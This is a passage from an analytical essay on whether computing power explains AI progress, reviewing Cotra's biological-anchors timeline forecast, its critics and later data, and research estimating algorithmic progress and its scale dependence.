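In protein folding, another of Naam's examples, a protein of moderate size might have 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, far too many to check. AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, sidestepped most of the search by learning from proteins whose shapes biologists had already worked out.

Branwen also argues that small advantages can have large consequences. The chess program Komodo was rated 476 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak, which gives it an expected score of 94% in a single game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. By Thompson and colleagues' figures, a program needs about a hundred times the computing power to gain 476 points. Someone who cares only about winning the match might think the extra computation worthwhile.

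This is a strong reply to anyone who infers from diminishing returns that powerful AI won't matter much, but the returns still diminish, as Branwen accepts. The chess example also depends on competition, where a slightly better player takes the whole prize. A weather forecast that is a third of a degree more accurate has no opponent to beat, though it is useful to millions of people.

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, raised a different problem, which is that some things are too uncertain to compute. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, quotes him on predictions that reach too far ahead: "Further computational power doesn't help you in this instance, because uncertainty dominates." Suppose a small error in measuring today's weather doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold,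 which takes about ten days. Halving the initial error would extend the forecast by one day, but a faster computer working from the same measurements wouldn't extend it at all.

Sotala agrees that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think that people are close to them. In a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best amateurs predicted political events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants did 100 days ahead. They did it largely by weighing more of the factors that could affect the outcome, presumably without having brains three times as powerful. So ordinary participants, at least, had room to improve. But an earlier study by Tetlock found that experts were no better than ordinary newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts, as we would expect if Lawrence's limit is close in that field. The limit probably varies a lot between tasks,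 and a single total for computation can't show that variation.

### The case for computation as the main driver

Computation can drive most of the progress despite diminishing returns if it grows fast enough. The computing power used for chess grew by 38% a year, or tenfold about every seven years. By Thompson and colleagues' line, that growth accounts for 34 of the 37.6 Elo points that programs gained per year.

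*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws advice for researchers from this kind of history. During a single project, the available computation hardly changes, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes far cheaper. Programs that rely on human knowledge then stop improving much, and simpler ones that can use the extra computation overtake them. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gives four cases. Deep search beat human chess knowledge in 1997, and search combined with learning from self-play did the same in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

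These cases are good evidence for the pace claim, since in each one the winning approach had to wait for enough computation, but they count against the identity claim. Sutton recommends "general methods", above all search and learning, because most methods can't use unlimited computation. The choice of method also mattered in Go, where programs improved sharply after researchers introduced a new search method, Monte Carlo tree search, in 2006, and computing power explains only half of the variation in their ratings. Sutton also chose his cases knowing how they ended, and all four come from fields where computation was plainly scarce, a complaint Hanson made in 1998 about Moravec's examples.

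*Reflections on 2025*, by Samuel Albanie, revives Moravec's argument under the name "the Compute Theory of Everything". Albanie, who works on AI evaluation, was formerly a computer-vision researcher at Oxford and spent months designing specialised networks by hand. In early 2021, a simple system with far more pretraining compute outperformed them. Moravec wrote that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware, and Albanie now regards that sentence as among the most consequential in the literature.

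That sentence states the pace claim, and Albanie's experience fits it well. His experience also gives some support to the measure claim, because the system with more training compute was the better one. But Albanie goes further when he sums up Moravec's thesis as intelligence being "a story about processing power". A contest between two vision systems can't establish that, especially since they also differed in design.

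Albanie expects no plateau, because he thinks the hardware due in the next few years will make the machines of 2025 look like pocket calculators. Thompson and colleagues also see progress as dependent on hardware, but they are more pessimistic. Progress was affordable because chips kept getting cheaper. If that stops, the next 242 Elo points will require ten times as much money as well as ten times as much computation.

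## What went wrong in the forecasts built on the brain's computation?

The most thorough forecast of this kind came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra estimated when somebody would be able to afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She put the chance at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Like Moravec, she used the brain as a yardstick, but he had compared the speed of a brain with the speed of a computer, while she estimated the total computation needed to train a machine to do what a brain does.

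### How fast is a brain?

Cotra took her starting figure from her colleague Carlsmith's 2020 report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four ways of estimating the speed a computer would need. The method he trusted most counts what the brain's parts do. A brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries a signal about once a second. If a computer needs one FLOP to reproduce each signal, it must run at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

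Carlsmith also tried Moravec's method of scaling up from the retina, but gave it less weight, partly because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain, as Sandberg had objected in 1998. He based an upper limit on the brain's energy supply, which restricts how much computing it can do because erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. He only briefly discussed estimates based on communication within the brain, because he hadn't checked them.

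He concluded that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s was plausible, and that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough. He saw less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. The plausible range covers a factor of 10,000, as wide as the gap between Sandberg's lowest and highest figures twenty-two years earlier.

Computers in that range already existed in 2020. A $10,000 chip ran at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at about 4 × 10¹⁷, yet neither could do what a brain does. Carlsmith's estimate applies only "given the right software", which he warned might be very hard to create. McCarthy had made much the same point to Moravec in 1976.

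Since then, developers have found a general method, training, that turns computation and data into programs nobody would have known how to write. One image-recognition program that Carlsmith cites needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. A forecaster who includes training computation in the threshold therefore accounts for at least some of the difficulty of producing the software.

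### Six thresholds

Nobody knew how much training a machine would need to match a brain, so Cotra used six estimates, which she called biological anchors. The blogger Scott Alexander gives rounded figures for them in *Biological Anchors* (2022).

| Anchor | What it counts | FLOP to train | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | A brain running until adulthood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
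| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome supplies | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Every nervous system in the history of life | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The lifetime anchor treats growing up as a training run. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. But a child doesn't start from nothing, because evolution has already shaped its brain. The evolution anchor includes the computation done during evolution by multiplying 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment by 10⁵ FLOP/s each and by 10¹⁶ seconds. It treats every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, because larger animals hardly affect the total.

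Cotra gave most of the weight to the three anchors based on neural networks. She assumed that machines would be about ten times less efficient than brains, so a network would have to run at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At ten operations a second for each parameter, it would have 10¹⁵ parameters, ten thousand times as many as GPT-3, the leading language model of the time. She then used scaling laws to estimate how much training such a network would need. The amount depends on the horizon, which is how long a system must act before it learns how well it has done. The horizon is about a second for a gambler at a slot machine and may be ten years for the founder of a company. Each step up in horizon multiplies the training compute by about a thousand.

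The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution found brains by searching among genomes, which contain far less information than the brains they produce, and that human researchers might be able to do something similar. Alexander was unconvinced and pointed out that one Japanese plant has a genome fifty times as large as ours.

Cotra's six weights add up to 90%. She kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six anchors were too low, as Epoch AI notes in its guide to her report.

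The anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, but the high and low ones largely cancel. Averaging the exponents with Cotra's weights gives 33.2, almost the same as the medium-horizon anchor alone. Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and found that keeping only the middle anchor would barely change the result.

### From 10³³ FLOP to a year

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, about twenty times all the money in the world. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years. She expected the budget for the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of a country's GDP.

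With algorithms halving the requirement every 2.5 years, the sum for the medium-horizon anchor goes like this. By 2025 the price has halved twice and so has the requirement, so the run costs a sixteenth as much, or $625 trillion. The $1 billion budget is too small by a factor of 625,000, or about 19.3 doublings. After 2025, cheaper computation supplies 0.4 doublings a year, better algorithms another 0.4, and bigger budgets 0.5:

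19.3 ÷ (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 15 years

That gives a date of about 2040. Cotra's median of 2052 is later, partly because she spread each anchor over a wide range of values and allowed for the possibility that the threshold is higher than all of them.

### Yudkowsky on brains and chips

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Cotra that the method was unsound however carefully she applied it. The piece is a series of imaginary conversations that begins with Moravec in 1988. Moravec had predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match his estimate of the brain's speed. By Yudkowsky's account, Moravec's hardware forecast was almost exactly right, but human-level AI didn't arrive when the hardware did.

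According to Yudkowsky, the date when human-level AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires given that knowledge. Moravec had a graph of only the first. Yudkowsky compared this to a joke "law" that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly right, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end, because nobody knows the required IQ today.

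He argued that measuring the brain doesn't supply the missing number, because brains and chips use computation so differently. Most neurons can fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does in an instant, such as recognising a face, can involve only about 100 steps in a row. The brain makes up for this by doing a vast number of things at once. A chip can do a billion steps one after another. It can imitate many slow parts working at once by taking them in turn, but slow parts generally can't imitate a long chain in which each step needs the result of the last. Someone building a spreadsheet from parts that ran at 100 steps a second might need a billion of them, but that wouldn't mean spreadsheets inherently need that much computation.

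Alexander illustrated the worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict space travel. The moon travels through space, and ships have been getting bigger for centuries, so the scientist predicts that ships will reach space once they are as big as the moon.

Yudkowsky's comparison of neurons and chips is convincing, and Carlsmith had already said that none of his methods directly reveals the minimum computation needed to do the brain's work. But if a chip can do that work with fewer operations than a brain, then the estimate based on the brain is too high, and a date based on it will be too late. Because the direction of the error is known, the estimate is still useful to a forecaster, as long as developers can find a program that works.

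### Karnofsky's upper bound

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, defended the report in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepted most of the weaknesses people had pointed out to him, but thought the method could still set a rough upper limit on the date. Cotra had made a similar argument. By the time somebody can afford to train transformative AI by brute force, somebody will probably have built it, either that way or by a cheaper method. An unforeseen kind of AI could bring the date forward, but that wouldn't refute the upper limit.

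The limit holds only if the computation-heavy route works at all, and Yudkowsky doubted it would. He suspected that a model with GPT-3's exact design, scaled up to brain size, would stop improving at a level not far above GPT-3's. The evidence so far is against him. GPT-6 Astra took thousands of times as much computation to train as GPT-3 and is far more capable. This is an imperfect test of his claim, because developers have also changed the design and added reinforcement learning.

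An upper limit of 2052 would be correct whether the event happened in 2028 or 2051, but anyone making plans needs to know which to expect. Cotra thought her method would overstate the chances in the next few years, when a lack of data or testing might cause delays, and understate them in the long run. On balance, she treated her median of 2052 as a rough central estimate, not only as an upper limit.

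Yudkowsky was also suspicious because Cotra's median forecast put strong AI about thirty years away, which is where forecasters always put it, according to an old joke called Platt's law. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts don't follow the rule very closely, and that "a few decades" may have been a good answer for a long time. In 2022, Alexander was also uneasy that, although Cotra had guessed many of her numbers, four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, as did most other forecasts.

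### The inputs that decided the date

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole report rested on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue and computation would keep getting cheaper. If it does, people will eventually be able to afford enough computation for anything, including a rerun of evolution. In a passage quoted in Alexander's review, Nostalgebraist also warned readers to be even more wary of Cotra's forecast for algorithms, because she had based it on a single paper and admitted that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

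That paper, by Hernandez and Brown, compared six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. The newest needed 44 times less training compute than the oldest to reach the same score, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time of two to three years for a transformative model. Image recognition is a narrow problem with a clear score, and large groups of researchers could work directly on improving it. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers had no such score and could make progress only indirectly. This argument was reasonable, but Cotra warned that some readers would shorten the halving time instead. They would have been right, because even 16 months turned out to be too long.

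*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) notes that Cotra put most of her work into the distribution of thresholds, which spans over 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little into the growth rates.

Changing several inputs at once could easily hide how much those rates mattered. When Alexander did this in 2022, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He had made the price of computation halve more slowly, every 3.5 years, and the requirement halve faster, every 1.5 years. The second change more than offset the first, so the delay must have come from his other changes, such as a spending limit ten times lower.

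A different test found more sensitivity. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* uses predictions of prices and spending from superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. With their figures, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. With her own, it passes 50% eighteen years earlier. (The superforecasters didn't believe the model's answer either. Asked directly, their median was 3.75%.)

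### Growth since 2020

In his review, Alexander compares the forecast with data from Epoch AI, using a 2025 report card by John Crox. Crox had graded a successor to Cotra's model that Tom Davidson published through Open Philanthropy in 2023. Davidson also treated effective compute as the driver of progress, but he included the help AI would give to AI research, which brought the forecast forward by about ten years, to the early 2040s. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them.

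According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, and it actually grew 10.7 times. Physical computation grew about 3.6 times a year, and better algorithms multiplied its effect by 3.0, where the forecasters had assumed only about 1.3. Alexander puts the distance that the forecast had to cover at twelve orders of magnitude. At the two rates, that takes:

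12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years

12 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years

The expected figure of 3.6 may be a mistake, since it matches the growth of physical computation alone. Crox puts Davidson's original assumption at about 2.5, and Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 multiply to nearly the same number. At 2.5 times a year, growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes 30 years, so the forecast error may have been larger than the review suggests.

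The new rate for algorithms has some support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates, all between about threefold and fourfold improvement a year, although researchers disagree about what such figures measure.

This input has a large effect. The table repeats the earlier calculation for three of Cotra's thresholds, using her figures for prices and spending but not her limit on spending. Only the rate of algorithmic progress changes, from 2020 onwards.

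| Threshold | Requirement halves every 2.5 years | Requirement falls threefold every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 2032 | 2026 |
| 10³³ FLOP | 2040 | 2030 |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 2047 | 2034 |

A threshold that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 shifts the date by about eight years at the slow rate and four at the fast one. A wrong growth rate for algorithms shifts it by ten years even if the threshold is exactly right. As the date formula implies, the forecast is more sensitive to errors in the growth rate than in the threshold, but Cotra did most of her work on the threshold.

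That lesson needs a qualification, because a threshold can be wrong by much more than a factor of 1,000. Crox changed both the growth rates and the threshold in Davidson's model, although Alexander writes only that it gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. The faster growth rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Cutting the threshold from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of 5,000, alone moved it from 2040 to 2032. Together the changes gave a date between 2028 and 2030, depending on how much growth slows down. So in this case the lower threshold mattered at least as much as the faster growth.

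The lower threshold is also much less certain. Crox assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and used Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% requires a millionfold increase in effective compute. Nobody can check this threshold against records of past training runs, as Epoch AI can with a growth rate.

### What each side got right

Cotra's forecast of physical computation was very accurate. Her assumptions imply that the largest training run of 2026 would use about 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and GPT-6 Astra used almost 10²⁷. She made that prediction when the most expensive run to date had cost a few million dollars at most. She was also right that progress would be smooth enough to measure as effective compute. Alexander sees only one surprising bend in the trends since 2020. It came in 2024, when models began to handle much longer tasks after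 developers let them compute more while answering.

Her lowest thresholds have been less accurate. GPT-6 Astra used about a thousand times the computation of the human-lifetime anchor. If algorithms have improved threefold each year, matching its training with 2020 methods would have taken about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is close to the short-horizon anchor. No economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed so far, though the economic effects of a new model may take years to appear.

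Yudkowsky was right that knowledge of how to build AI was the factor most likely to upset the forecast, and that the date would probably be earlier than Cotra thought. But he expected the upset to come from a new kind of AI that wouldn't fit on her graph. He argued that if better algorithms were just a multiplier on computation, older methods with enough extra computation should match newer ones. In a challenge quoted in *Bio Anchors*, a page on Alexander's earlier essay, he said that Cotra's model, as he read it, implied that techniques from before deep learning should be able to reproduce any achievement of 2021 with about fifty times the computing power. He plainly thought they couldn't. Alexander took this to mean that the model allowed for ordinary progress in algorithms but not for a change of paradigm. Since 2020, though, ordinary progress has been fast enough to upset the forecast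 by itself.

Alexander credits Nostalgebraist with the most useful general point, that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses. Nostalgebraist mainly doubted Cotra's guess about the price of computation, but that price fell about as fast as Cotra expected. The error came from the guess about algorithms, which Nostalgebraist mentioned only in an aside.

Karnofsky's upper limit can't be proved wrong before 2052. It is also too early to say that Cotra's date was wrong. Alexander calls it implausible because people who follow the subject now expect human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, but those are forecasts too. The data since 2020 have, however, refuted Cotra's growth rate for algorithms.

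Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had concluded that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used fixed numbers for key growth rates, such as those for prices and algorithms. Cotra had given only the threshold a wide range, of more than 20 orders of magnitude. If the rate for algorithms had ranged from her figure to a threefold gain each year, the 10³³ threshold alone would have given dates anywhere from 2030 to 2040.

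## If better algorithms are counted as computation, what is being measured?

Cotra's forecast went wrong mainly on one input, the rate at which algorithms improve. Forecasters usually include that input by forecasting effective compute instead of physical computation:

effective compute = algorithmic factor × physical computation

The factor is 1 for the algorithm the forecaster starts from. If a newer method gets the same result with a quarter of the operations, its factor is 4, and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP using that method counts as 4 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP. This factor is the method's *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times as much computation the older algorithm would need to get the same result.

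Counting better algorithms as computation fixes an obvious flaw in the idea that more computation means more intelligence. The schoolchild's trick for adding up the numbers from 1 to 100 takes three operations but counts as 99 effective ones. The date formula also barely changes. In the earlier example, training compute grew fivefold a year and took 4.3 years to rise a thousandfold. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and takes about two and a half years to do the same.

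The largest training runs of 2018 used 300,000 times as much computation as those of 2012, and image-recognition algorithms had become 25 times as efficient. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) multiplied these two figures to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They meant that somebody would have had to scale up the methods of 2012 by that much to match the systems of 2018, adding parameters, data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Nobody has run that experiment, and they called this part of their work speculative.

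### How researchers estimate the factor

To get the 44-fold saving that Cotra relied on, Hernandez and Brown retrained old and new programs to the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network whose top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of images. The most efficient program, EfficientNet, reached that accuracy with 1/22 as many passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass.

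The figure depends on some small choices. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its designers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. The figure also depends on the task. In translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold saving in only three years. They got nearly the same rate of progress for two different accuracy targets in image recognition, but *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) calculates that the rate could vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one. Early programs can reach an easy target with a little more computation, so better algorithms seem to matter less.

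The 44-fold saving also excludes any computation that AlexNet saved over earlier programs. No earlier program had reached AlexNet's accuracy, and nobody knows how much computation one would have needed to do so.

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics instead of retraining. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with each one's size, training data and loss on standard collections of text. They then took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and replaced the number of parameters N and training tokens D with "effective" amounts that grow over time:

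effective N = N × e^(at)  and  effective D = D × e^(bt)

Here t is the number of years since the start, and a and b are the rates that best fit the data. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b even if the amount of hardware stays the same. The fit implied that the computation needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

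Extending that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives the usually quoted gain of 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive, and no saving they observed in their data reaches even 10,000-fold. Over nine years, their confidence interval implies a gain of between about 200-fold and 3 million-fold.

Their formula also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some developers have better algorithms than others, and that they decide how much computation to use after seeing how well their algorithms work. A company with a better method may choose to train on less data than its rivals. Extra data would then look less useful than it is, and the formula would attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

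There is some sign of this. In experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, the exponent for data is about 0.37, but in Ho and colleagues' fit it is about 0.04. Their method divides by that exponent, so their estimated rate of progress could be about nine times too high. If that error applied to the whole estimate, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold. Whitfill offers this only as a first pass, since the exponents could differ for many other reasons. If companies with better algorithms tend to use more data, the method would underestimate progress instead.

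In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, who co-wrote the language-model study, calls Whitfill's criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". His best guess is that the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, including gains from later stages of training, but he would not be surprised by anything from twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly fall of 16-fold to 60-fold by fitting a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached each level of capability with the least computation up to that point. A thousandfold saving would take ten years at twofold a year, but less than two years at fiftyfold.

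### A name for the remainder

Economists estimate technological progress in a similar way. They work out how much extra output a country should have got from its extra workers and machines, and they attribute the rest to better technology. This remainder is called the Solow residual, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that the algorithmic factor is usually a residual too. The conventional model is:

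capability = A × T

T is training compute and A is the algorithmic factor. Nobody can observe A directly, so researchers calculate it by dividing capability by T.

If computation triples and some index of capability rises twelvefold, A must have risen fourfold. If the index had risen thirtyfold, A would have risen tenfold, and if the index had not changed, A would have fallen to a third. Any result fits the claim that capability follows effective compute, because A takes whatever value makes the claim true. The model can therefore fit past data perfectly without giving any evidence that intelligence is a kind of computation.

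A residual also includes everything the researcher left out. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by Beren Millidge, argues from experience that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better training data. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate the two. Some of the residual may even be ordinary computation that somebody else carried out. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned by imitating a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of BERT's training compute. The apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which had to exist before DistilBERT could imitate it.

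The circularity disappears when researchers measure the factor in one setting and use it to predict results in another. For example, they can use a 44-fold saving on images to predict the saving on translation, though that prediction turns out to be poor. Predictions across scale matter more to a forecaster. Effective compute uses a single multiplier, so a method that saves three-quarters of the computation in a small training run should also save three-quarters in a run a million times larger.

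The schoolchild's trick fails this test because its compute-equivalent gain depends on how many numbers are added. The trick always takes three operations, so it saves nothing on the numbers from 1 to 4, which need only three additions. The gain is 33 on the numbers from 1 to 100, and 333,333 on the numbers from 1 to a million.

### Taking a language model apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the same pattern in language models by trying to rebuild the 22,000-fold gain from its parts. They first ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, with newer and older versions of each component, and compared how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss.

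| Component | What it does | Gain from the newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | 1.87× |
| Optimiser | Works out how to adjust the parameters | 1.67× |
| Position encoding | Marks the order of the tokens | 1.44× |
| Activation function | Determines how each unit responds to its input | 1.17× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Sets the size of the adjustments during training | under 1.05× |

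Even these modest gains don't multiply when the changes are combined. Four of the components changed after 2017, and multiplying their separate gains predicts a 3.55-fold improvement, but when Gundlach and colleagues replaced all four together, the difference was only 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't suit each other. Testing one part at a time can therefore exaggerate what each contributes.

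Before Transformers, the standard language model was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. At this small scale, moving from an LSTM to a modern Transformer produced a 7.9-fold gain. Including other researchers' estimates for innovations that the team didn't test, such as better data, brings the total to about 76-fold. That leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

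Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at many sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) had already proposed separating advances that depend on the amount of computation from those that don't. In the new runs, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with computation. Each tenfold increase in computation cut the Transformer's reducible loss by about 19% and the LSTM's by about 14%. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. By contrast, a Transformer with the four older components improved at almost the same rate as the modern one, so a single multiplier describes the effect of changing those components quite well.

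They found another scale-dependent gain in how developers divide computation between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase in computation into larger models, and Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022. Following the old advice wastes a larger share of the computation as training runs grow, at least beyond the sizes that Kaplan's team had tested. This part of the reconstruction is calculated from Hoffmann's formula and assumes that developers had followed the old advice.

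Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 model. Because the gains multiply, the researchers used logarithms to work out each gain's share.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the logarithm of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

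The two changes whose benefits grow with scale account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total gain is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better data or untested innovations might explain the difference.

The exact total is uncertain. Reviewing an earlier version for Epoch AI, Ho objected that it extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. In the current version, changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% can move the total to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860, even if the curves still match the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and Transformers may have a larger advantage on longer ones. The experiments themselves showed the gap widening, so that finding is more secure than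 the gap's projected size.

The theory that two old inventions explain nearly everything is probably too simple for the years since 2019. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs explains none of that reduction. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates that algorithms improve about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. Over seven years, that rate would produce a factor of about 27, leaving another factor of 26 to explain. Some of that may come from better data.

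### Progress relative to what?

If a method's advantage grows with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method researchers compare it with. Suppose a new design is 10 times as efficient as an old one at 10²² FLOP, and this advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. A company adopts the new design, never changes it, and trains a model with ten times more computation each year. Researchers who use the old design as the baseline would find that algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, while those who use the new design would find no progress.

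| Year | Physical computation | Gain over the old design | Gain over the new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²² FLOP | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 10²³ FLOP | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 40 | 1 |
| 4 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 80 | 1 |

A researcher who uses the old design as the reference finds that algorithms are improving by 100% a year, while one who uses the new design finds no improvement. Both have measured correctly, although nobody has invented anything since the first year. If the company runs out of money and trains its next model on 10²⁵ FLOP again, the first researcher's trend predicts a gain of 160, but the actual gain stays at 80.

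Gundlach and colleagues calculate the same effect for real designs. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, and assume that computation grows 4.1-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency then rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow when measured against ordinary Transformers, because the gain over them stays at a factor of two.

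This matters for any forecast in which spending slows down. If computation grew by 50% a year, roughly the rate at which chips improve, the 63% would drop to about 15%. A forecaster who kept using 63% would expect effective compute to rise a thousandfold in 7.7 years, but it would take 12.7. Epoch AI acknowledges that *GATE* has this weakness, because it applies one software multiplier to all computation and can't represent improvements that vary with scale.

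### Could algorithms advance without more chips?

Cunningham and colleagues accept that capability = A × T is the wrong model, and illustrate the problem with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. With T at 4, improving A from 1 to 4 raises capability from 4 to 16, but improving it from 4 to 4,000 adds nothing. Better algorithms then have no effect until there is more computation. If real AI worked like this, automated researchers could produce much better algorithms and still gain little from them on existing chips.

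They also give a reason to doubt that conclusion. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they were scaling up. A company that expects ten times as many chips next year has little incentive to look for methods that work best on the chips it has, and researchers without large computers can't test methods meant for them. If computation stopped growing, researchers might turn to getting more from small training runs, as some university groups already do. Past data can't settle the question, since they come from years when computation kept growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* therefore treats scale dependence as a possible argument for or against an explosion of progress driven by software alone.

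There is also evidence that progress continues when computation stays the same. Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model from 2025 that used about the same amount of training compute. The newer model did much better on a broad test of academic knowledge, and Ho translates this gain into a two- to fivefold saving in compute a year. He also notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. The extreme model can't be right for all kinds of improvement, though it may describe some of the most important ones.

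### The computation that discoveries take

An algorithm that runs on a small computer might still require a large one to discover. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computation researchers had used to develop 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which one H100 at full speed could do in eleven hours.

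A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. About half would have been possible under a limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, or with only eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on computation alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This is evidence against a strong version of the pace claim, that new ideas arrive only as fast as new chips.

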